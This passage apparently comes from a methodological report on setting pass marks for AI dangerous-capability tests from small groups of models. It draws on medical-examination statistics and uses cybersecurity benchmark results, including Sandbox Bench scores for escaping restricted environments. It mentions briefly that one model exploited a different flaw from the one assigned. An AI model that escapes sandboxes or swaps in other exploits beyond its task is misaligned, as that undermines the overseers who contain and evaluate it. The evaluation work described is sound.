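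When McGown and colleagues recalculated 94 stations with these positions, every station's cut score rose, by about one percentage point on average. Only one more student out of 1,191 failed the whole examination, because few students had scores near the pass mark. The assumption matters more when there are few examinees and none is borderline. In the five-candidate example, the examiners' average positions move the cut score from 51.1 to 53.3. The examiners also disagreed about where to place the borderline pass, with a standard deviation of 0.15. With the same candidate scores and the other grades left where they are, an examiner who put it at 0.18 would get a cut score of 48, and one who put it at 0.48 would get 58.5.

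The method also assumes that average scores rise in a straight line from grade to grade. In the example, failing candidates average 42 and those with grade 2 average 60. Borderline candidates might average 45 if most questions need a skill people learn late, or 57 if they need one people learn early. The five results are compatible with either. Organisers often check the fit with R-squared, the share of the variation in scores that the line accounts for. Here it is 0.97, close to the maximum of 1, but a high R-squared doesn't rule out a bend at a grade that nobody received.

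Finally, there should be candidates on both sides of the border. Without the two who failed, the example gives a cut score of 50, which is close to the original only by luck. The line now runs through 60 at grade 2 and the best candidate's score of 70 at grade 3, and the organisers have to extend it down to grade 1. If the best candidate had scored 74, the cut score would be 46, and if 66, it would be 54. So a better performance at the top lowers the standard for everyone, which makes no sense. With the two failing candidates included, a four-point change in the best score moves the cut score by less than half a point.

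Homer and colleagues found real cases of this kind. At a station about a urinary problem, one examiner gave nearly everybody high scores and high grades. R-squared was only 0.10, and the cut score was the highest in the station's 22 runs. The examiner was probably lenient, but generous marking can raise the cut score because a nearly flat regression line predicts almost the same score for a borderline candidate as for a good one. At another station, an examiner used only two of the five possible grades for 22 candidates. The organisers preferred the cut score from an earlier examination with a full year group.

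Homer and colleagues studied three kinds of examination with small cohorts and considered 5 to 14 per cent of the stations unsuitable for borderline regression. They concluded that the method generally works with few candidates if their abilities vary enough and the stations are well designed.

### The two methods compared

In 2006, Timothy Wood, Susan Humphrey-Murto and Geoffrey Norman compared borderline regression with a modified borderline-group method, in which the physicians who examined the candidates also made the borderline judgements. Their examination had ten stations and 59 candidates. *Quantifying error in OSCE standard setting for varying cohort sizes* (Homer, Pell and colleagues, 2016) reviews this work and reports that the standard error at each station was around 2 per cent for regression and about half a percentage point higher for the borderline-group method. The standard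 error is the typical amount by which a cut score would vary if different candidates had taken the test. Because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of candidates, the borderline-group method would have needed over 50 per cent more candidates to match the regression's standard error. Wood and colleagues gave no standard error for the examination as a whole.

The choice of method mattered much more at one station, where 12 of the 59 candidates were borderline. Park and colleagues report that 69 per cent of candidates passed under the borderline-group method and 92 per cent under the regression, a difference of about 14 people. The examiners' six grades included two borderline ones, "borderline unsatisfactory" and "borderline satisfactory", and all 12 borderline candidates had received the higher one. The borderline group therefore consisted entirely of people the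 examiners considered just good enough, and using their typical score as the cut score failed many of them.

Park and colleagues conclude that the cut score from regression reflected the candidates' performance better. That is plausible, although the argument relies on the examiners' own grades, not on later evidence of who was competent. If the scale has two borderline grades, the cut score can be the score that the regression line predicts for a grade halfway between them. *Assessing the validity of an OSCE developed to assess rare, emergent or complex clinical conditions* did this for an endocrinology examination, using 3.5 on a six-point scale.

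In larger examinations the two methods often agree. Chan and Tan compared them on a Malaysian examination with 15 stations and 70 to 75 candidates a year. The overall cut scores in 2018 were 69.15 per cent for the borderline group and 69.47 for borderline regression, and in 2019 they were 68.74 and 68.76. The methods agreed less well at single stations, though the differences largely cancelled out in the total. At one station in 2019 the borderline group gave 63.8 per cent and the regression 67.4, while at another the borderline group gave the higher score by nearly three points. A developer who sets a cut score on one test of dangerous capability would have no other stations to offset an error.

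The borderline group method doesn't always give the higher cut score. *OSCE Standard Setting* (Smee, Coetzee and colleagues, 2022) compared three borderline methods on an examination of 112 nurses. All three cut scores were between 64 and 65 per cent, but the borderline group method gave the lowest because some members of the group had scored poorly. The method's bias is therefore hard to correct without knowing who is in the group.

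### What the regression would need from AI evaluation

To use borderline regression on a test of dangerous capability, a developer would need experts to grade many AI models against the capability threshold. Virologists might watch each model help a beginner plan laboratory work, then grade the model 0 if it was clearly below the threshold, 1 if borderline, 2 if above and 3 if far above. The developer would plot the models' test scores against these grades and read off the score at grade 1.

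The experts would have to grade the models without knowing their test scores, for the same reason as in the contrasting-groups method. Clinical examinations are a poor example to follow, because the same examiner usually gives both the score and the grade after watching a single performance. AI evaluators could do better by having the experts observe tasks that are not on the test. Hiding each model's name would also help, since an expert who knows that a model is the newest may expect it to be the most dangerous.

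Borderline regression would need finer grades than the public record provides. If a developer says only that some models are above a threshold and the rest are below it, there are two grades, and the regression line joins the average scores of the two groups. The cut score would then be halfway between those averages only because somebody had decided that borderline is halfway between the two grades.

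The small number of models is a further difficulty. Lunn and colleagues report that the usual minimum for borderline regression is 50 to 70 students. In their 2016 study, Homer and colleagues drew repeated samples from larger examinations and considered the error unacceptable below 50. A medical school with a small group can also use results from a larger one. Tavakol, Pinner and Doody, in *The Bayesian borderline regression method*, do this for students who resit an examination, combining their few results with those of the full year group at similar stations. AI evaluators have no earlier large group of graded models to use in this way.

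Old and weak models are easy to find, and experts could quickly fill the lower grades with them. But the line would then have to extend past the highest grade in the data. Suppose experts grade a model 0 if it gives no useful help, 1 if it gives a little, 2 if it gives a lot and 3 if it is on the border of the threshold. If four models with grades 0, 1, 1 and 2 score 40, 62, 66 and 88 on a 100-point test, the line gives a cut score of 112 at grade 3, which no model could reach.

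Inconsistent grading would cause the opposite error. When experts disagree at random about what deserves each grade, the fitted line becomes flatter, and the predicted borderline score moves towards the group's average score. This raises the cut score in a class of mostly competent students but lowers it among mostly harmless models. With a lower cut score, the developer would get more false alarms but miss fewer dangerous models.

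## How small the groups can be

Medical schools often examine only twenty or thirty people at a time, so their researchers have measured how having fewer examinees affects a cut score. Their results are a fair guide for groups of about fifty and a rougher one for groups of fifteen. For smaller groups, most conclusions have to come from arithmetic.

### Evidence from clinical examinations

Homer and colleagues (2016) used the results of four clinical examinations at two medical schools. Each examination had 17 to 21 stations and 272 to 327 students. From each one they drew 1,000 random samples of 15 students, another 1,000 of 30, and so on up to the full cohort. They set a cut score for every sample by borderline regression, then took the standard deviation of the 1,000 cut scores at each cohort size as the standard error for that size. The table shows the range of standard errors across the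 four examinations, as a percentage of the available marks.

| Students | Standard error, whole examination | Standard error, average station |
|---|---|---|
| Full cohort | 0.3–0.4 | 1.1–1.5 |
| 50 | 0.7–0.9 | 2.6–3.5 |
| 15 | 1.3–1.7 | 4.9–6.8 |

Above 200 students, the standard error of the cut score for the whole examination was below 0.5 per cent. Homer and colleagues set their minimum of 50 students by comparing the error in the cut score with the error in a student's own score, which is typically 2 to 3 per cent in these examinations. With 300 students, the error in the cut score is so much smaller than this that it hardly affects who passes. With 50, it is close to 1 per cent and starts to matter. The error grows smoothly as the cohort shrinks, with no jump at 50.

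A single test has no other stations to offset an error in its cut score, so the figures in the column for stations apply. They are about four times as high, and a standard error of 5 or 6 per cent would be normal with 15 examinees.

These were small samples drawn from large cohorts rather than cohorts that were small to begin with. Large schools need many examiners for each station, and differences between the examiners add to the error. Homer and colleagues estimated that their figures might be about 20 per cent too high for a school with one examiner per station. But candidates in a small specialist examination may be more alike, which makes regression harder.

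The 2020 study by Homer and colleagues used data from real small cohorts. They called a station problematic if its grades and scores were only weakly related (an R-squared below about 0.4) or if the examiner had used too little of the grade scale. In the General Medical Council's test for doctors who qualified abroad, 5 per cent of 3,564 stations were problematic. The figure was 14 per cent of 66 stations in a second round of examinations for medical students who had done poorly in the first, with 15 to 55 students at a time, and 12 per cent of 64 stations in examinations for physician associates, who work alongside doctors, in cohorts of 23 to 26.

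The two studies seem to conflict, partly because they measured different things. The 2016 study estimated how far the cut score would move if other students had sat the examination, while the later one mainly checked whether the regression line fitted well enough to use. The later study calculated a standard error only for the physician associates, and it was about 1 per cent for the whole examination. Homer and colleagues called this acceptable because it was lower than earlier work had predicted for so few candidates, although in 2016 they had called errors of about that size unacceptable. So "usable" depends on how much error the user can tolerate, and neither study can determine how much is tolerable for another test.

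In the General Medical Council's data, cut scores for the same station on different days typically had a standard deviation of 5.6 per cent of the scale. Only 3 or 4 per cent would be expected from the 2016 results for 30 to 35 candidates, and the change of examiners from day to day probably explains much of the difference.

### Why spread matters as much as numbers

The other part of the explanation is how much the candidates differ in ability. The usual formula for the standard error of a borderline regression cut score is:

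standard error = (s / √n) × √(1 + (d / g)²)

Here s is the typical distance of scores from the line, n is the number of examinees, d is the distance from the average grade to the borderline grade, and g is the standard deviation of the grades. The error is smaller when the grades are widely spread, and larger when most examinees are far from the borderline grade, because d is then large.

Suppose scores typically fall 10 points from the line and the average examinee is one grade above borderline. With 25 examinees whose grades have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is 2.8 points. If the standard deviation of their grades is only 0.4, the standard error rises to 5.4 points, and it would take about 90 examinees with that same spread to bring it down to 2.8.

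This fits the 2020 results fairly well. The General Medical Council's test had the fewest problematic stations and the highest failure rate, about 26 per cent at a typical station. Most medical school examinations have few failures, so they need a large cohort to get a reasonable number of weak candidates. The physician associates were an exception, because they failed less often than the medical students in the second round (about 12 per cent against 18) yet had slightly fewer problematic stations.

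Moreno-López and Hope (2022), in *Can borderline regression method be used to standard set OSCEs*, reached a similar conclusion with dental students at Aberdeen. They compared borderline regression with a modified Angoff method, in which judges discuss estimates that differ widely. The two cut scores could be within five marks of each other when the stations worked well. They were far apart when examiners used only three of the five grades and overall scores were low, or when scores did not rise linearly with grades.

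Many of the stations appeared in several years' examinations, so Moreno-López and Hope could check how stable the cut scores were. Where examiners had used at least four grades and R-squared was above 0.5, a station's cut score varied across years with a standard deviation of about 1 mark out of 25. At the poorer stations, they found that the same performance could pass one year and fail another.

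### The arithmetic of very small groups

The borderline-group method sets the cut score at the median of the borderline examinees' scores. If those scores follow a normal distribution, the standard error of the median is about 1.25 times their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of examinees. With a standard deviation of 10, this gives a standard error of 1.3 points for 100 examinees and 6.3 for four. The formula is meant for larger groups, and the exact figure for four is nearer 5.5. With four examinees, the cut score could still be 11 points, or two standard errors, too high or too low.

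For contrasting groups with equal weights and the same spread, the cut score is halfway between the two group means. Its standard error is:

standard error = ½ × standard deviation × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. The table compares the methods when the standard deviation is 10 and there are 30 incompetent examinees.

| Borderline or competent examinees | Standard error, borderline group | Standard error, contrasting groups |
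|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 25 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

The contrasting-groups errors are smaller partly because a mistake in one group's mean moves the halfway point between the two means by only half as much. But this advantage depends on the two groups having the same spread, and four scores are too few to tell whether they do.

If there is only one competent examinee, the standard error is 5.1 points with 30 incompetent examinees and still 5.0 with 1,000. Testing hundreds of weak AI models would therefore barely make up for a shortage of dangerous ones. The 100 examinees per level that Zieky and Perie suggest would give a standard error of 0.7 points.

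### Bootstrapping a cut score

These formulas cover only simple cases. Bootstrapping, the technique behind the 2016 study, can estimate the error of a cut score from almost any method. The analyst draws examinees at random from the actual group, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new sample is as large as the original. The analyst calculates a cut score from this sample, repeats the process 1,000 times, and takes the standard deviation of the resulting cut scores as the standard error. The middle 95 per cent of them gives a rough interval for the cut score.

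With contrasting groups, it is best to draw from each group separately. If the analyst instead draws from a combined pool of 30 incompetent examinees and one competent one, about 36 per cent of the samples will contain no competent examinee and so give no cut score.

Drawing from each group separately has a worse problem, because a group of one always gives the same sample. The bootstrap then treats that examinee's score as if it were known exactly. In this example, the bootstrap standard error would be about 0.9 points, when the true figure is 5.1. A group of four is little better, because it has only 35 possible samples and none can include a score that the four did not get.

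*What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) explains that bootstrap intervals are too narrow in small samples. The bootstrap standard error of a mean is too small by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), or 13 per cent for four examinees. The simple interval, which is the middle 95 per cent of the resampled means, also makes no allowance for estimating the spread from the same few scores. For four examinees with symmetrical scores, it is only a little more than half as wide as it should be.

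Drawing a large sample from a small group doesn't make up for having few students. Homer and colleagues drew samples of 15 from about 300 real students, so they could see how much groups of 15 differ. Moreno-López and Hope instead built simulated cohorts of 150 and 1,000 from their own small ones. A simulated cohort of 1,000 gives a very steady cut score, but it repeats the same few students many times. It can be used to check whether the regression is fragile, but not to estimate what 1,000 other students would have scored.

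### When the groups don't overlap

Suppose four incompetent examinees score 40, 45, 50 and 55, and the only competent one scores 75. Any cut score above 55 and up to 75 sorts all five correctly, so the data can't show which is best. Statisticians call this complete separation. If the groups overlap at a single boundary score, the separation is quasi-complete and causes much the same problem. *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression* (2015) illustrates both with an example in which age predicts an outcome perfectly, except possibly at exactly 25.

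Logistic regression fails when the groups don't overlap. It fits the S-shaped curve that gives the highest probability to the observed outcomes. Without overlap, a steeper curve always fits better, and the best fit would be a vertical step somewhere in the gap, so no finite slope is best. *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (2018) recounts that Albert and Anderson proved in 1984 that this happens if and only if there is separation.

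Software may not reveal the problem, because it often prints ordinary-looking estimates. *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation in generalized linear models with large data sets* (2023) calls these estimates "mere artefacts". According to *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, they are rather arbitrary and depend on settings such as the rule for when the program stops searching. With a single test score, the analyst can easily check for the problem by seeing whether the lowest score in the competent group is above the highest score in the incompetent group.

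A clean gap between the groups can come from an excellent test or from having too few examinees. *An investigation of penalization and data augmentation to improve convergence* gives strong effects and too little information as the two main causes of such separation. In the earlier invented example, with group means of 45 and 70, even the best cut score misclassifies 11 per cent of each group, yet a sample of four incompetent examinees and one competent examinee would separate completely nearly nine times in ten. Separation can occur even when the predictor is useless. *Randomization-based Inference for MCP-Mod* (2024) simulated clinical trials of a treatment with no effect and found complete separation in 18 per cent of trials with 49 participants, 3 per cent with 98, and none with 490.

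### What a penalty or a prior adds

Statisticians deal with separation by adding information from outside the data. One way is to penalize very steep curves, so that the best curve has a finite slope. The usual penalty is the one David Firth proposed in 1993. Bayesian analysts do something similar with a prior, which specifies which slopes are plausible before they see the data. *Evaluation of logistic regression models and effect of covariates for case–control study* describes a prior from Gelman and colleagues, a common default for separated data, that gives slopes near zero the most probability but allows for large ones.

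The five examinees above show how much this choice can matter. The slope of the curve is how much the log-odds of being competent rise with each extra point. Suppose the analyst uses a normal prior for the slope, centred on zero, and takes the most probable curve. A small standard deviation means a firm belief that the slope is gentle.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Fitted slope | Cut score |
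|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 65 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 66 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 71 |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 88 |

The scores are the same in every row, but the cut score ranges from the middle of the gap to 13 points above the only competent examinee. Most of this variation comes from the unequal group sizes. The four-to-one ratio has more effect when the curve is flatter, so a prior that favours gentle slopes raises the cut score. Counting the competent examinee four times, which weights the groups equally, keeps the cut score between about 61 and 65 whatever the slope. Anyone using a penalty or prior with unequal groups should decide on the weighting first. Even then, the standard error from having so few examinees is nearly 6 points.

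This dependence on the prior can also occur with more than five people. *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (2021) simulated 1,000 data sets of 25 observations each. The results were highly sensitive to the prior when the groups were completely or nearly separate, and much less sensitive when they overlapped well. A simple precaution is to repeat the calculation with several reasonable priors and publish all the cut scores.

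*Performance of Firth-and logF-type penalized methods in risk prediction* reports that Firth's penalty pulls the average predicted probability towards 50 per cent, because it also affects the part of the equation that sets the overall level. On a test of dangerous capability, if few models are dangerous, the predicted probabilities of danger will tend to be too high and the cut score too low. That may be safer than setting the cut score too high, but a developer should choose it deliberately. The study recommends an alternative, the log-F penalty, which does not affect the overall level.

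A method that produces a finite estimate may still understate its margin of error. *Jeffreys-Type Penalized GEE for Correlated Binary Data with an Odds-Ratio Parameterization* (2026) tested penalised methods on simulated data with quasi-complete separation and correlated observations. The ordinary method failed every time, while the penalised methods produced an estimate in at least 99.87 per cent of cases. In small samples, however, their confidence intervals contained the true value less often than they should have.

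Another solution is to collect more data until the groups overlap. *Bring More Data!* found that this works adequately but is less efficient than applying Firth's correction to the original data. A developer who has already tested every relevant model also cannot collect more data.

### How schools cope with small groups

Schools can pool several years' examinees into one larger group. In 2016, Homer and colleagues suggested this for stations that examiners had reused unchanged, and the stable cut scores at Aberdeen's better stations support the idea. Pooling requires people in the same category to score alike from year to year. If this year's borderline candidates have practised the station and last year's had not, the pooled cut score will fit neither group. The Aberdeen team therefore compared the means and standard deviations of different years before combining them. This check is sensible,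 but with about 20 students a year it would detect only large changes.

A group too small to set its own cut score can sometimes use an earlier one. A pass mark from a full year group can apply to a few weak students who resit, as long as the test is the same and a given score still reflects the same skill. In their 2020 study, Homer and colleagues describe a second-round examination for only 15 students. Regression seemed to work at 11 of the 12 stations, but at the other it predicted a negative mark for a failing student. The organisers used earlier cut scores for all 12 stations.

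In four of the six second-round examinations, regression on the small group tended to give a cut score about 5 per cent higher than the earlier one borrowed from the full cohort. Homer and colleagues could not explain the difference, but wondered whether examiners mark differently when they know the candidates are weak and the stakes are high.

Tavakol and colleagues' Bayesian method for resits uses the full cohort's regression line as a prior. They write that this eliminates any anxiety about small samples. That claim is too strong, because with few new results the cut score will mostly reflect the old ones, and the old line may no longer apply.

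Borrowing becomes harder when the test changes, as AI capability tests often do. The organisers must then find the score on the new test that matches the old cut score, a process called equating. Livingston and Lewis (2009), in *Small-Sample Equating With Prior Information*, propose doing this for very small groups by using previous equatings of other versions of the test. Their method needs a history of similar tests as well as an earlier cut score. Equating researchers also use the word *small* differently. *The biggest equating study in the world ever* compared methods on samples of 50 to 2,000 examinees, and even 50 is more than most conceivable groups of dangerous AI models.

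The remaining option is to have experts judge the questions, which requires neither a stable population nor any examinees. Bramley (2020), in *Comparing small-sample equating with Angoff judgement for linking cut-scores on two tests*, simulated how well this works for carrying a cut score from one 60-mark test to another. When the experts' estimates of difficulty correlated at 0.6 with the true difficulties, which is typical of published studies, the cut score was usually off by a little over 2 marks. Equating with 90 randomly chosen examinees per test gave errors of 1.5 to 1.8 marks. But when the 90 came from three schools, the error was slightly larger than the experts', because examinees who resemble one another provide less information than the same number chosen at random.

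Bramley's simulation favoured the experts by assuming that they judged the average difficulty and the spread of difficulty correctly. Real judges tend to think easy questions are harder than they are and hard questions are easier. The physician associates' examinations show the same pattern. In one, the Angoff cut scores for different stations spanned 19 percentage points, compared with 39 for regression. The overall cut scores were closer, at 69 per cent for Angoff and 66 per cent for regression, and only one more student would have failed under Angoff.

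Gray, Darling-Pomranz and colleagues (2023), in *Managing very small scale objective structured clinical examinations*, found much sharper disagreements when 19 physician associate students were examined at Sheffield. They considered regression unsound for such a small cohort, so two examiners watched each performance. One filled in a checklist with an Angoff cut score, and the other judged whether the student could do the task safely. At one station, 17 students failed on the checklist but none failed the safety judgement. At another, where students had to advise a caller who might be having a heart attack, seven failed on the checklist but 13 failed the safety judgement, since very few had told the caller to get an ambulance. An Angoff cut score can therefore be too high or too low, and neither error depends on the number of examinees.

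Whichever remedy the organisers choose, they can adjust the final cut score to allow for its remaining error. Homer and colleagues suggest raising a medical pass mark, so that weak students don't pass by luck. On a test of dangerous capability, the organisers should instead lower the cut score, so that the test misses fewer dangerous models. In the example with 30 harmless and four dangerous models, lowering the cut score by two standard errors takes it from 57.5 to about 52. If the group means are right, the test would then miss about 4 per cent of dangerous models instead of 11, and flag about 24 per cent of harmless ones instead of 11.

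## Using the AI models that exist as reference groups

By the end of 2026, developers had designated several AI models, so the group of dangerous examinees is no longer empty. A developer may designate a model because it has concluded that the model has the dangerous ability, or because it hasn't been able to rule the ability out and has added safeguards as a precaution. Only the first kind of designation clearly puts a model in the dangerous group.

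### Who is in each group

GPT-6 Astra has been through both stages. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability in cybersecurity. On 1 September, it said it now believed Astra met the threshold, and attributed the change to further evidence. Astra had therefore been a doubtful case for three and a half weeks mainly because OpenAI didn't yet know enough about it.

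In biology, Astra is still a doubtful case. It scored above the indicative threshold on three of four tests for the High level, although two of those tests may have become too easy. As a precaution, OpenAI treats it as High, but says further laboratory studies may change this conclusion.

OpenAI had taken the same approach in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, an assistant that browses the web and operates a computer. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But the company's previous models were already very close to the High threshold, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together take a model over it. Seven invited experts each spent three to five hours with a version trained not to refuse. They thought it could greatly help graduate students with laboratory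 experience, but that inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgement.

The news site gentic.news reports that Anthropic was also uncertain whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold when it gave the model a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, in 2025.

Anthropic is surer of some judgements than others about its Mythos models, which are its most capable for cybersecurity and biology. It treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, which concern known weapons. It judges the model to be below CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, but says this is much less clear than for earlier models. *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on the release, reports that the company found it "difficult to say" how far the model would enable people with undergraduate-level knowledge. Anthropic goes further with Mythos 5.1, judging that it does have CB-1 capabilities, but still places it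 below CB-2, with some uncertainty.

The newest model in the line is Mythos 5.2. According to its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic limits access to vetted organisations because the model could do harm in both fields, but the page doesn't assign a CB level. Restricted access is not a classification, so a standard setter should look for the model's category in its system card.

| Model | Threshold | Developer's position |
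|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | High, biology and chemistry | Treated as above |
| Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 safeguards | Treated as above |
| Claude Mythos 5 | CB-1 | Treated as above |
| Claude Mythos 5 | CB-2 | Judged below, less clearly than earlier models |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | CB-1 | Judged above |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | CB-2 | Judged below, with some uncertainty |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | Judged above |
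| GPT-6 Astra | High, biology and chemistry | Treated as above |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical, biology and chemistry | Judged below |

A precautionary designation resembles the borderline grade that Shulruf and colleagues criticised, because it reflects the judge's doubt more than the examinee's ability. If standard setters put models with this designation in the higher group, the cut score will estimate where developers start to worry, not where models become dangerous. That may be a sensible point to add safeguards, but the developer should explain that the cut score marks where concern begins.

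Models whose classification is doubtful may also score no higher than models below the threshold. On a virology test in 2025, ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models that OpenAI had not treated as High. The contrasting-groups method can't produce a useful cut score when the groups' scores overlap that much.

Some models in the lower group may be misclassified too. According to the article on gentic.news, gaps in measurement bias developers towards concluding that a model hasn't crossed a threshold. Wrongly placing a dangerous, high-scoring model in the lower group raises the cut score. One precaution is to calculate the cut score with the doubtful models in the higher group, in the lower group and left out, and to publish all three results.

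### A cut score on ExploitBench

Cybersecurity is the best field to try the method in, because OpenAI has judged Astra to be above the threshold there. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University created ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting real software flaws. According to the research group Epoch AI, the benchmark contains 41 patched flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.

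For each flaw, the model receives a short description, the vulnerable source code and the patch, but no example of an attack. OpenAI awards credit for up to 16 steps, from reaching the flawed code to running any code the attacker wants. If the model reaches the last step in any of its five attempts, it gets full marks for that flaw. The final score is the average over the 41 flaws.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 100 per cent for Astra and 78.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, previously the company's best model for cybersecurity. Two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, scored 81.7 and 43.4 per cent. OpenAI judged all the models except Astra to be below Critical, so the higher group has one member and the lower group has three.

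The groups' scores do not overlap, so any cut score above 81.7 and up to 100 classifies all four models correctly. The table shows where several reasonable rules would set the cut score.

| Rule | Cut score |
|---|---|
| Just above the best model judged below Critical | 82 |
| Halfway between the group averages | 84 |
| Halfway between the group averages, leaving out Luna | 90 |
| Middle of the gap | 91 |
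| 50 per cent rule, with three models below Critical and one above | 99 |
| Astra's own score | 100 |

A new model that scored 88 would be in the higher category under the first two rules and in the lower one under the rest. Leaving out Luna moves the cut score by six points, although Luna's score is so far below the others that it is little help in deciding where danger begins. The 50 per cent rule gives 99 because of the three-to-one ratio and the wide spread of the lower group's scores. That result is only rough, since three scores are too few to establish the spread and a score of 100 can't belong to a bell-shaped curve.

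One positive case shows that a Critical model can score 100, but not how low such a model can score. If the next Critical model comes from the same population as Astra and ties are impossible, it has an even chance of scoring below Astra. With n Critical models, the chance that the next one scores below all of them is 1/(n + 1). To reduce that chance to 5 per cent, a developer would need 19 independent Critical models.

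The same reasoning applies to false alarms. If a developer puts the cut score just above the best of three harmless models, the next harmless model has a one in four chance of exceeding it, and probably more if models keep improving. Since missing a dangerous model is usually the worse mistake, a cut score near 82 is easier to defend than one near 100. It still isn't a safe lower limit, because the data don't rule out a Critical model that scores 75.

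The test also cannot distinguish Astra from a much more capable model, because both would score 100 per cent. Astra reached that score even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested, so its ability may be well beyond what the test can measure.

OpenAI was also concerned that Astra had learnt about old flaws in training. On one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different known flaw and used it to run its own code. OpenAI therefore built a version of the benchmark with 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed from June to August 2026. The table compares the four models on this and other cybersecurity tests, with scores in per cent.

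| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 100 | 78.5 | 81.7 | 43.4 |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | 31.5 or 39.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| ExploitGym (attacks on known flaws in many programs) | 42.4 | 30.3 | 22.1 | 11.6 |
| SEC-bench Pro (finding flaws in JavaScript engines) | 85.4 | 79.1 | 66.3 | 34.2 |
| Sandbox Bench (escaping restricted environments) | 45.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

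Every test separates Astra from the other models, by anywhere from 6 points on SEC-bench Pro to 41 on Sandbox Bench. On the newer version of ExploitBench, OpenAI has published two scores for Astra, 39.0 in the launch announcement and 31.5 in a later appendix to the system card. The midpoint of the gap is about 22 with the higher score and 18.5 with the lower one. The newer version is still a better place for a cut score than the original because it leaves room for models to score above Astra.

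OpenAI has also revised the original test's scoring formula and the system on which it runs the test. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity* gives OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol before these revisions as 73.5 per cent, five points below the September figure. A developer should retest all the reference models after such revisions, or at least not combine old and new scores.

Models from other developers would enlarge the groups, but a benchmark score is not enough to place a model in one. OpenAI reports a score of 70 per cent for Claude Opus 5 on ExploitBench, but the company's Critical designations concern its own models. Someone would have to judge Opus 5 against the same definition before it could join either group.

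### The test was part of the evidence

Livingston and Zieky wanted judges to finish classifying people before seeing any test scores. OpenAI did not classify its models that way. When it announced that Astra was Critical, it cited the model's perfect ExploitBench score as one example of its evidence. Because that score helped put Astra in the higher group, the higher group is expected to score well.

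This problem is worse in the lower group. OpenAI used its automated tests to judge GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and noted that GPT-6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI therefore placed the model that scored 81.7, the bottom of the gap, below Critical partly because of scores like that one.

A test by OpenAI's security experts could provide a more independent classification. They asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used, well-protected software. They supervised it for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to suggest ideas or directions. Astra could use the web and up to 64 copies of itself as assistants.

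Astra had a working attack on a browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the build it attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took less than 12 hours to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

GPT-5.6 Sol did not get as far. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), it found bugs and building blocks for attacks in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. The GPT-5.6 system card gives a similar reason for keeping the models below Critical.

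This evidence is much closer than ExploitBench to the definition of Critical, which concerns unknown flaws. It also leaves less room for bias, because an attack either works or doesn't, whatever the experts think of the model. But the experts might still give a model with impressive benchmark scores more time or better tools. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.6 Sol refers only to "the conditions tested" and doesn't specify how long the model had. If Sol had less time than Astra, the comparison partly reflects the effort spent testing each model.

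Applying the definition also requires judgement. One route to Critical requires attacks on "many" hardened systems, but the experts' evidence covers only a browser and an operating system. The security company Irregular tested Astra separately and found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. However, it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. A strict judge might have left Astra among the doubtful cases, though OpenAI's decision still seems right given the consequences of a mistake.

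Limiting the groups to models with this kind of evidence leaves one model in each, GPT-5.6 Sol at 78.5 and Astra at 100. A developer could add more models by choosing the targets, time limit and tools in advance and giving every model the same task. Astra's attacks ran for about 53 hours in total, so repeating the work with a dozen older models looks feasible, although the experts' time would be expensive. Ideally an outside organisation would run the tests, and its experts would not know which model they were watching or how it had scored.

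Biology has no equally clear result that evaluators can safely observe. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, discusses how far Anthropic's CB-2 judgement depends on labour-intensive human evaluations. This reliance makes the judgement slow and hard to repeat, but it also helps a standard setter, because a judgement based on human work is more independent of the automated test that needs a cut score.

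### Counting models overstates the sample

Counting model names can overstate the number of examinees, because several names can refer to the same model or to products that run on it. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share their weights, so Anthropic inferred that Fable 5 would be about as well aligned as Mythos 5. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are also one model. They scored 74.6 and 75.3 per cent, respectively, on a benchmark of scientific tasks, and Anthropic attributes the gap to Fable's safeguards. OpenAI's dots, a set of always-on assistants, run on Astra, so they would not add an examinee either.

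Models with different weights can still be closely related. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Sol and Luna with the same types of data and methods as Astra. Successive versions from one company also tend to share much of their data and methods, and the same staff often test them with the same software. Anything unusual in the shared data, methods or testing affects all their scores.

A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much information this costs:

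effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

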